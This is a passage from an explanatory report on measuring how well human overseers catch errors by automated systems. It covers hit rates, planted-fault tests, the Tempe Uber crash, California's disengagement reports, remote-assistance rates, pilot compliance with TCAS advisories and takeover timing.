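| Correct outputs rejected | 49 of 980 | about 10 of 980 |
| Share of all judgements that were right | 94.9% | 97.6% |

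B intervenes far less often than A and has higher overall accuracy. Someone who approved everything would be more accurate still, at 98%. A company that ranked its staff by accuracy, or by how rarely they override the system, would prefer B to A, although B misses 14 of the 20 errors.

B's reluctance to reject outputs only partly explains the missed errors. If B rejected more outputs, until the false-alarm rate also reached 5%, the hit rate would rise to about 56%. To catch 90% of errors, B would have to reject about 30% of correct outputs. Telling B to be stricter would help somewhat, but B needs better training, a clearer picture or more time.

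Which of the two a company should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A does less harm overall if a missed error is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a needless rejection. The ratio is surely much higher for a car about to pass a loading school bus, but it may be lower on a fast road, where an unnecessary stop is itself dangerous.

Gaube and colleagues list three things an overseer might achieve, from least to most demanding: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together with the system than either would alone. Even A does not achieve the third if all mistakes count equally, because the software alone makes 20 mistakes and the two together make 51, mostly needless rejections. Adding A is an improvement only if a missed error is at least 2.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection. Anyone who claims that a human makes the system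 safer should therefore state how harmful they assume each kind of mistake to be.

How errors are counted can make these figures misleading. Someone other than the overseer has to decide which outputs were wrong, preferably without seeing the overseer's answer. A correct rejection that comes too late to affect the vehicle should count as a miss. A remote assistant's hit rate also leaves out every error for which the car didn't request help.

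Small samples also make the hit rate hard to estimate. If an assistant catches 18 errors out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 70% to 97%. As the software improves, errors become rarer, so it takes longer to get a precise estimate. One way around this is to introduce errors deliberately.

### Tests with planted faults

Airports have for years tested X-ray screeners on the job with a method called *threat image projection*. During an ordinary shift, software merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. For checked luggage, it may instead show a stored picture of an entire bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and logs whether the screener caught it. Because the airport knows which threats were planted, it can calculate a hit rate without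 waiting for real ones.

Laboratory research suggests that people miss more threats when threats are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In experiments that Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007, people who seldom met a target became readier to answer "nothing there", but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped reduce this tendency afterwards. A 2013 study found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

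The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, cites a finding that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that seldom fails. Improving the software can therefore make the overseer worse at detecting its failures.

Planted faults may counteract this, since the overseer sees errors more often and learns immediately about any they miss. But because planted faults can improve the overseer's performance, a hit rate from a week with many of them will probably overstate how the same person would do in a week without any. The safest course is to keep planting them at a steady rate for as long as the safety case relies on the result.

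The method would transfer best to remote assistance, where the work arrives in separate cases, much as a screener's arrives in separate bags. The company could show an assistant a recorded session in which the software makes a wrong suggestion, and block the assistant's answer from reaching any vehicle. If assistants caught 180 of 200 planted errors, the confidence interval for the catch rate would narrow to roughly 85% to 93%. The company would need enough staff that a planted question never delayed a real one. It would also need realistic video from every camera, because an assistant who can spot the fakes will take special care with them.

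Supervising drivers are harder to test. Testers can't add a fictional child to the driver's view through the windscreen, and making a car steer wrongly in traffic would endanger people. A test track or simulator avoids the danger, but the driver knows that something is about to happen. Before the Tempe crash, Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including some that crossed away from a crosswalk. The operator in the crash had completed Uber's training. Tests like these can show that someone is able to respond to a pedestrian, but not whether they will be watching on an ordinary night several months later.

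Driving differs from airport screening in two other ways. A screener can hold a bag while deciding, but a car keeps moving, so every planted driving fault needs a deadline for the driver's response. Because driving is continuous, someone also has to decide what counts as one chance to raise a false alarm, such as a minute of driving or a single manoeuvre. Companies that choose differently will report different values of *d′* for equally good drivers.

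### Evidence of attention

Attention is much easier to monitor than judgement. Gaze-tracking cameras in a car estimate where the driver's eyes or head are pointing and can sound an alarm if the driver looks away for too long. Trains and ships have simpler devices from conventional automation. A train's *vigilance device* requires the driver to press a button or pedal at intervals, or to move another control, and applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. A *bridge-watch alarm* lets a ship's officer go between 3 and 12 minutes without resetting it. It then shows a light, sounds an alarm on the bridge and, if nobody responds, alerts someone elsewhere on board.

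These devices can detect an overseer who is asleep or absent, but not always. An inquiry into the 2003 Waterfall rail accident near Sydney concluded that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had kept a safety pedal pressed down. Even a prompt response from a healthy person shows little about judgement, because pressing a button can become a habit. Gaze is also limited evidence, because a driver can look straight at a cyclist without noticing them, and a remote assistant can study the right picture and still misread it.

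Attention records are more useful for showing that an overseer is ineffective than for showing that one is effective. An overseer who is looking at a phone can't see a pedestrian, whatever their hit rate in training. But one who watches the road all day may be excellent at detecting hazards or may barely distinguish them from harmless events (a *d′* close to zero).

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system (ADS) still under development, and one operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency.

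According to the NTSB, the ADS first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases to avoid hard stops for hazards that weren't there. It did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact.

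The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

No single record would have settled what the operator was doing. The car's inward-facing camera filmed the whole trip and showed that she spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes of movement on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had logged no interaction. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but records from a video-streaming company showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

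The NTSB then examined whether an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. From there, an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Because the operator might have seen Herzberg earlier, while still in the bend, the NTSB put the time available to react at 2 to 4 seconds. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

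The forward-facing video alone would have suggested that Herzberg could not be seen until about 2 seconds before impact, when she first appears in it. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably more than the camera had captured. In a police test, an officer driving towards a colleague with a bicycle saw her from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible, but not that a typical driver would have noticed her at once.

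Judging overseers by their response to alarms can also be misleading. According to the log, the car alerted the operator about 19 minutes before the crash that the ADS was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. On that evidence she was doing her job, but avoiding the crash required her to notice an error that the car had not alerted her to.

Uber could have discovered the problem from the inward-facing video, but its managers told investigators that they checked it infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed nine. It kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell whether phone use was almost universal, as 18 operators caught in 20 checks would suggest, or rare, as 18 in 2,000 would.

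The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Her file was clean and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but neither fact measured how well she watched the road. The performance award Uber gave her for the last quarter of 2017 didn't measure this either, because it was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

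Uber had also removed a safeguard. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB noted that a second person can spot a hazard and reminds the first of their duties. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and installed a camera that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. This was a clear improvement because review no longer depended on a colleague's complaint, although the camera still checked only the operator's attention.

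### Control rooms and remote desks

An air traffic controller who works with AI recommendations makes many more recorded decisions in an hour than a test driver who is watching a vehicle drive itself, so the controller's performance should be easier to measure. Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control as one of four examples for their framework, which divides oversight into three layers. *Real-time* overseers deal with individual outputs, *systemic* overseers look for patterns and change the system, and *compliance* overseers check that the organisation follows its rules.

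In one illustration from air traffic control, software forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts flight paths, warns of possible collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. The controller can accept a recommendation, modify it, reject it, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or switch the function off. Controllers can also compare the software's predictions with radar, flight strips and messages from ground staff. These sources matter for epistemic access because they give controllers grounds for doubt that don't come from the software.

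The control room logs every action and conversation. At the systemic layer, engineers examine which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected, along with intermediate steps such as the wind estimates used to predict a path. From these records, they could calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each kind of recommendation. They would need to simulate the rejected recommendations, since no aircraft flew those paths.

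The illustration's main measure of success, though, is the number and severity of safety incidents, followed by late arrivals and AI errors that cause no incident. A control room could do well on all of these because the software was good or there was little traffic, even if its controllers accepted every recommendation. The illustration includes no measurements of real controllers, so it is better evidence of what to record than of how well controllers perform. It does name two risks that a measurement should take into account. Responsibilities may be unclear between controllers and their supervisors, and workload may be heavy, so a hit rate measured on a quiet morning may not hold at the busiest hour.

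For remote desks, the obvious place to keep such results is the assistant's certification record. California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, set qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A January 2026 draft of the rules, the California DMV's *Express Terms*, would let a remote assistant advise the vehicle, revise its goals or tasks, or command it to reach a minimal risk condition.

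Requests for advice vary, and someone who interprets traffic cones well may be poor at judging a police officer's gestures or a school bus's lights. A general certificate for "remote assistance" would hide this. A more informative one would list each type of request with the date of the last test, the number of planted faults, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The company could then route school-bus questions only to people who had shown they could answer them.

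Such a record would also be better than waiting for mistakes. Waymo's policy of decertifying any assistant who makes one removes only those whose errors have come to light, not an assistant who approves everything and has been lucky so far.

### Whether oversight mainly shifts blame

Some critics doubt that any of this makes oversight worthwhile, arguing that companies put a human next to an automated system chiefly to have someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this danger and, citing the researcher Ben Green, warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. They also cite M. C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

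The events after Tempe give the critics considerable support. In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and said the police should investigate the operator further, as Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

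Yet Uber had left much to her by removing the second operator and delaying the car's emergency braking. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system whenever the ADS was driving, because the two interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency among the contributing factors.

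The case doesn't fit the critics' argument perfectly, because the operator was not in an impossible position during those few seconds. She had working brakes, a clear view and probably enough time. A separate question is whether people can be expected to stay alert through whole shifts in a car that almost always drives itself correctly. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and described her distraction as a typical effect of complacency. It also called her longest look at the console a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both descriptions seem fair, since an operator can be wrong to do this even if a company can foresee that some operators will.

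Sterz and colleagues divide responsibility by holding that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A company that withholds any of these can't consistently hold the overseer responsible for the result. More than one party can meet the conditions at once, so blaming the operator doesn't clear the company. People who have held such a role seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of decision support in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are overseers' views of their own part, which a court or an employer may not share.

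Measurement is the best reply to the critics, because it can show that a job is too hard before anyone gets hurt. If a company plants faults and finds that its assistants catch 30% of them on average, it can't plausibly treat the next miss as one person's lapse. It has to change the task or stop counting on the human in its safety case. If most assistants catch 90% and one catches 30% under the same conditions, the company has good reason to retrain that person or give them other work. Regular video checks at Uber could have shown how common phone use was and whether one person could do the job alone.

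This reply works only if the company keeps the unflattering results and someone outside can see them. Otherwise, the company could use the scores selectively and tell an assistant who passed a test in March that a miss in April must be carelessness. The scores are evidence against that, because Overseer A, with a hit rate of 90%, will still miss about two wrong outputs in every thousand decisions at the error rate assumed above. The company knew that when it gave A the job, and it should have a second safeguard for those two.

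## Counting overrides, disengagements and requests for help

Measuring a hit rate takes a lot of work because someone has to find the errors that the overseer missed. Counting how often the overseer stepped in is much easier, and for about ten years California published such counts for the companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads. But a low count can mean either that the system seldom went wrong or that the overseer seldom noticed when it did.

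### Four rates and what they count

| Rate | Number on top | Number underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | System decisions that the overseer replaced or blocked | All the system decisions that the overseer could have judged |
| Disengagement rate | Switches from automated to manual operation | Miles in automated mode |
| Assistance rate | Requests for remote help, or answers to them | Trips, miles or hours of driverless operation |
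| Rejection rate | Human answers that the vehicle refused to act on | All the human answers that reached the vehicle |

One event can count toward several of these rates. A supervising driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist overrides the system and, if it switches off, also disengages it. A system that hands back control in heavy rain produces a disengagement but no override. A remote assistant who rejects a car's proposed path and suggests another overrides the car without disengaging the system.

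Assistance rates are the most open to interpretation because a request can be counted at several stages. The car opens a session and may resolve the issue before anyone looks. If it doesn't, a person answers and either confirms the car's plan or changes it. For example, if a fleet drives 5,000 miles and opens 1,000 sessions, the cars might resolve 700 without help, while assistants confirm the plan in 200 and change it in 100. The company could truthfully report one request every 5 miles or one changed plan every 50 miles.

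The choice of denominator also matters. One request for help an hour is one every 60 miles for a truck travelling at 60 mph on a freeway, but one every 12 miles for a robotaxi averaging 12 mph in a city. A company can also lower its rate per mile without improving the software by adding easy miles.

The rejection rate measures how often the software turns down a human agent's suggestion. May Mobility told Senator Markey that its system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo's letter to him cites a video in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into it. Counting such delays as rejections would raise the published rate. Rejections also need to be sorted by whether the advice was right, because a fleet that rejects 5% of suggestions may be filtering out bad advice or ignoring people who can see something the cars can't. Cars can also fail to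 reject bad advice, as the Waymo car in Austin did when it acted on the wrong advice about the school bus.

### Necessary, precautionary and mistaken interventions

An intervention is *necessary* if the system was about to do something wrong. It is *mistaken* if the system was right and stepping in didn't help or made matters worse. It is *precautionary* if the person acted before anyone could tell whether the system would get it right. Good test drivers make many precautionary takeovers, because waiting to see whether the car will brake for a child could endanger the child.

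Necessary interventions count towards the hit rate and mistaken ones towards the false-alarm rate. Precautionary ones could count towards either, so someone has to judge what would have happened without the intervention. The driver can give a reason straight away but knows only what was visible from the seat. A reviewer can study the video later but already knows how the scene ended. Engineers can rerun the scene in simulation without the takeover, though they have to assume how everyone else on the road would have behaved.

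Google's report to California for September 2014 to November 2015, one of the first of its kind, listed 69 occasions on which test drivers took control for safety. Google then simulated each one and concluded that the car would probably have hit something in 13. The drivers may therefore have prevented 13 collisions, or some other number up to 69, depending on how far one trusts the simulator.

A company that runs simulations before reporting takeovers could leave out the inconvenient ones. A January 2026 draft of California's new rules, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, prevents this for the failures it covers by requiring companies to report them regardless of what a simulation predicts about the outcome.

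It would be sensible to record the driver's reason within minutes, have someone outside the software team classify the takeover from the video, and keep both labels when they disagree. Cases that nobody can settle should stay in a separate category. If 100 takeovers include 20 necessary ones, 10 mistaken ones and 70 that remain unclear, then between 20 and 90 were justified. Reporting that range, though it is wide, is more honest than assigning all 70 to one side to get a single figure.

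### What an override rate depends on

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. *H* is again the overseer's hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Rejected wrong decisions then make up *eH* of all decisions. Correct decisions are 1 − *e* of the total, so rejected correct ones make up (1 − *e*)*F*. Adding the two gives:

- override rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*
- uncaught errors = *e*(1 − *H*), also as a share of all decisions

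Two imaginary remote desks, North and South, show how little the override rate may reveal.

| | North desk | South desk |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate, *e* | 2% | 5% |
| Hit rate, *H* | 90% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Correct decisions overridden | 0.49% | 0.29% |
| **Override rate** | **2.3%** | **2.3%** |
| **Uncaught errors** | **0.2%** | **3.0%** |

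The two desks override the system equally often, but South lets through 15 times as many errors as North. A manager who reviewed only the overrides would think South was the better desk, because about 88% of its overrides were justified, against 79% of North's.

Trends are just as ambiguous. Suppose North's override rate falls from 2.3% to 1.4%. Better software could explain the fall if its error rate halved to 1%, in which case uncaught errors would drop to 0.1% of decisions. Tired staff could also explain it if the software stayed the same and their hit rate dropped from 90% to 45%, but uncaught errors would then rise to 1.1% of decisions.

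What separates these cases is a review of the decisions that the overseer *accepted*. In a random sample of 1,000 accepted decisions, a reviewer would expect to find about 2 errors at North and 31 at South. Write *R* for the override rate, *p* for the share of overrides that were justified and *m* for the accepted errors as a share of all decisions. Then:

- *e* = *pR* + *m*
- *H* = *pR* / (*pR* + *m*)

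For North, *pR* is 1.8% and *m* is 0.2%, which reproduce the error rate of 2% and the hit rate of 90%. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires at least the share of overrides that were justified and the share of accepted decisions that were wrong. It also requires the software version and the driving conditions, because *e* changes with both. The required sample size is a statistical question for the monitoring plan.

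### California's disengagement reports

The first reports came out in January 2016. Under the old rule, a company with a testing permit filed one report a year, covering 1 December to 30 November. The report listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. For every disengagement, it also listed the type of road, whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could follow.

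In cars with a test driver, the rule covered events in which the car detected a failure of its own technology or safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. Companies decided for themselves what safety required. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, a news article on one year's reports, points out that companies had so much leeway that the results could mislead.

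People used the disengagement reports to compare companies. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) describes 48 reports for 2018, which critics took as a sign that the technology was falling short of the hype, although results varied widely between companies. In a 2018 study of filings from 2014 to 2017, Francesca Favarò and colleagues calculated the average mileage between disengagements and sorted the causes, but described the data as fragmented and the regulations as having several shortcomings. Some companies objected to the reporting exercise. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in an essay called "The Disengagement Myth" that the figures were a poor guide to whether a car was ready for service.

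Nuro's figures show why such comparisons are difficult. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data* lists 34 disengagements in 68,762 miles for the company in 2019, or one every 2,022 miles. Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group, reports 244 in 157,561 miles for 2025, or one every 646 miles, about three times the 2019 rate. The group said the 2025 result was not "exactly a vote of confidence" for a robotaxi that Nuro plans with Uber and Lucid. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have tested a new vehicle on harder streets, or told its drivers to take over sooner. The disengagement rate alone cannot establish which explanation is right. Nor can Nuro's statement to Markey that it has driven 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, since alert test drivers may have prevented some.

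Statewide totals were no easier to interpret, because a statewide rate would partly reflect which companies were testing that year. Companies reported 4,498,066 test miles for the year to November 2024, about 12% of them without a driver, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). They reported more than 9 million in each of the years before and after, according to the California DMV (2026) and its earlier announcement.

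The reports left out a lot of driving. They covered only testing, not commercial service, and Waymo now drives more miles across the United States in a week than the 3.3 million it reported for a whole year of tests in California. The rules also exclude driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. That is how Tesla could record no autonomous test miles in the state for a sixth year running, even though many of its customers use "Full Self-Driving" (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*).

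#### Why the state dropped them

In April 2025 California proposed expanding its disengagement reports. Companies would have had to file monthly, state the software version and choose a cause, such as a perception error or a pedestrian's action, from a fixed list. Any takeover the test driver thought appropriate would have counted. For driverless cars, so would cases in which a remote driver or assistant stepped in to bring the car to a safe stop, even if the car had not requested help.

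The rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 contain none of this. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it mixed safety-critical failures with precautionary and routine interventions. Commenters had asked for a narrower measure to avoid burdensome reporting of deactivations unrelated to safety.

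The DMV was right about the mixture, as the two desks show. Its account of the old rule is less convincing, because it describes the rule as covering *any* deactivation, when the text covered a deactivation only if there was a failure or safety required a takeover. If companies also reported routine takeovers, the definition was unclear, and clarifying it would have been one remedy. The 2025 proposal had partly done this by putting takeovers into separate categories.

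#### What replaced them

Companies that test with a driver on board now report a *dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure*. This is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. Degraded performance also counts. Companies report a failure only if the test driver took over in response. The monthly report includes the time, coordinates and cause.

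Under the January text, the duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, so an effective date of 28 April puts the start in late August 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the other new reports, which cover miles, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. A company's permit type determines which ones it must file. Companies still report their miles, so anyone can calculate a failure rate.

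The hard-braking reports are a useful addition because they don't depend on an overseer noticing anything. They record what the car braked for, including "no recognized object", so they should reveal some of the system's false alarms.

The public record no longer includes precautionary or mistaken takeovers, and the new measure may also miss some necessary ones. In the Tempe crash, no component of the Uber car had broken, but its software had repeatedly misclassified Elaine Herzberg. If the operator had been watching the road and had braked in time, the takeover would have been a reportable disengagement under California's old rule, because safety required the driver to act. Under the new rule, it depends on whether the company regards a misclassification as a malfunction. A strict reading would include it, but the company makes that judgement first, so companies still have some of the leeway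 that made the old reports hard to compare.

These reports contain almost no record of remote help. Companies operating without a driver on board file no failure reports of this kind, and a remote assistant's involvement appears only if the car becomes immobilised and the company lists remote assistance among the attempts to move it. The reports therefore do not show how often assistants correct or approve a car's plans.

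### The rates that seven companies withheld

In his letter of February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles start remote-assistance sessions, and in what proportion of sessions human input changes the vehicle's driving plan. His office reported that none of the companies would disclose how often its staff intervene.

Waymo keeps detailed figures by city and time of day, which it uses to plan staffing, and says that requests per mile have fallen materially. It argues that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding its system's performance, because the car settles the vast majority before an agent has answered. This is a good reason not to publish the number of requests alone, but Markey also asked for the share of sessions that change the car's plan, which leaves out requests the car settles by itself. Waymo also argues that publishing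 the figures could reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors.

May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, and said that publishing these rates could mislead because companies calculate them differently. That is true at present, but it is a better argument for a common definition than for withholding the rates. Nuro said that the requested operational details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. A yearly average seems unlikely to help an attacker, although hourly figures might show when a desk is close to its limit. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Zoox described how its sessions work but gave no number. Tesla skipped question 1(c) and said near the end of its reply that some answers would reveal trade secrets.

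Motional came closest to giving a figure. It wrote that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This may be great progress, but the percentages are consistent with either a fall or a rise in the total number of interactions. Suppose 90 of 100 interactions in some period of 2022 concerned obstacles. If the number of other interactions stayed at 10, obstacle requests have fallen to fewer than one and the total to about 11. If obstacle requests instead stayed at 90, other requests have grown to 1,410 and the total to 1,500.

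Markey (2026) told NHTSA that the refusals raise questions about the "true level of autonomy" of vehicles that the companies advertise as fully autonomous. In a statement on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he was preparing a bill with reporting requirements.

One reason to disclose how often cars request help is that, without this frequency, even a reliable figure for the assistants' accuracy doesn't show how much bad advice reaches the road. If assistants get one answer in 1,000 wrong, a fleet that needs 1,000 answers a day will receive about one wrong answer a day, and a fleet that needs 50,000 will receive about 50. This is a better and more practical argument for disclosure than the one about autonomy, because a car that requests help often may simply be cautious. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argues that frequent requests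 are not about safety and need not hurt the business either. A regulator could collect the rates in confidence under a single definition, which would meet the objections about trade secrets and comparability.

#### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, disclosed more, but only after a newspaper reported that its workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt, by then its chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that Cruise's cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023). A spokesperson then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles.

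These figures counted sessions, most of which the cars initiated. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) quotes Vogt as saying that the car resolved many of them "before the human even looks at things", and that many others were requests for confirmation that took seconds. The newspaper had called the sessions interventions, but Cruise regarded them as requests. Cruise never said how many ended with a person changing the car's plan.

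The two rates are at least consistent. At an average of 12 mph, a car covers four to five miles in 20 to 25 minutes, and 2–4% of that time is between about 25 seconds and a minute. That is a plausible average for a mix of quick confirmations and longer problems.

A year earlier, GM Authority's *Remote human supervision may be required for autonomous vehicles* (2022) had reported that Cruise relied on humans for less than 1% of driving time. The increase might be due to the cars performing worse, harder streets, a policy of requesting help earlier, or a change in what counted as assistance.

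Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its agents can answer requests for help. About 70 agents are on duty at all times, which comes to about 11,760 hours a week. Waymo says its fleet covers more than four million miles a week, so agents have at most 10.6 seconds per mile. If an answered session takes half a minute, they could handle no more than about one every three miles. The real rate must be lower, because agents spend part of each shift waiting and some of them deal with collisions and the police, but the published staffing figures don't rule out a rate like Cruise's.

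### Collision-avoidance advisories in aviation

An override rate is much easier to interpret when the correct response is fixed in advance. Airliners carry a *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), a conventional system that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If there is a risk of collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", and the pilot normally flies the manoeuvre by hand. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) explains that pilots must obey at once, even if an air traffic controller has told them something different.

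The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although TCAS had told them to climb. The other crew was descending as TCAS had instructed. All 71 people on board died.

The rules treat *e* as zero in the formula, so the override rate equals *F* and every departure from an advisory counts as an error by the pilot.

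*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, measured how often pilots comply with collision-avoidance advisories. It used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit a message when they receive an advisory, so the study could count advisories without relying on reports from pilots or airlines. It found 1,256 initial advisories, roughly one for every 7,000 flight hours, and assessed the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds.

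*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed only 38% of advisories, and that in 58% of cases they either didn't follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, puts the share who manoeuvred in the opposite direction at 34%. Compliance had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of advisories correctly.

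Some of this depends on how the researchers scored compliance. Their *Method A* follows published guidance and checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after a set time. But the standard pilot model allows five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration. A pilot who matched the model exactly would therefore take 8.1 seconds and narrowly fail an eight-second test. An aircraft that was climbing when it received a "descend" advisory would need longer.

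The researchers therefore added *Method B*, which allows for reaction time and gives credit for a change already under way. The two methods produce different rates from the same flights, and compliance also varies with the type and duration of the advisory. These differences probably help explain why Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, which also cites Eurocontrol, says that pilots fail to follow advisories correctly in "more than 40%" of cases rather than 58%.

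For "climb" and "descend" advisories, FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that about half of pilots fell short of the required vertical speed even with a generous margin. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft whose pilots complied passed each other with more vertical distance between them, which is some evidence that the compliance measure reflects safety as well as obedience.

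Radar can't show why pilots didn't comply. A pilot might have been startled, misread the display, or seen the other aircraft and decided that the manoeuvre was unnecessary. The radar system also updates only every four seconds, which is a serious limitation when the test lasts eight seconds. An airline's own flight data have finer timing, and the airline can speak to the crew. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B indicators in 2025 to a dashboard that lets participating airlines follow their compliance. Airbus offers a different remedy, an autopilot that can fly the advisory on suitably equipped aircraft while the pilots monitor it.

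## Measuring how fast a human can recover control

In the Eurocontrol study, a pilot could pass or fail on the same flight, depending on when the researchers checked the aircraft's vertical speed. Takeover times for drivers and remote assistants similarly depend on which events start and end the measurement, so a figure such as "three seconds" means little unless both are known.

### Where the clock starts and stops

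Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) while its fallback user reads. Roadworks have changed the lanes, and the software starts to follow an old lane marking towards a barrier. The times below are invented.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The car starts to follow the wrong line |
| 2.0 | The software detects that something is wrong |
| 2.5 | The car requests a takeover |
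| 3.3 | The user's eyes return to the road |
| 4.6 | The user's hands reach the wheel |
| 5.5 | The user makes the first effective steering movement |
| 12.0 | The car is steady in the correct lane |

The takeover time is 2.1 seconds if measured from the request to the user's first touch of the wheel, 3 seconds if measured from the request to the first effective steering movement, and 5.5 seconds if measured to that movement from when the car first goes wrong. The recovery time is 12 seconds. All four figures are correct, but a company that published only the first would give a flattering picture, because that figure omits the 2.5 seconds before the software requested help.

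The Tempe crash is an extreme case of how much a measured response time depends on its starting point. The operator began to steer 0.18 seconds after the car's alert, but she had already looked up, so that figure does not show a remarkably fast reaction. Measured from when the software first detected Elaine Herzberg, her response took 5.58 seconds. The second figure reflects what went wrong much better, but it combines the software's delay with hers.

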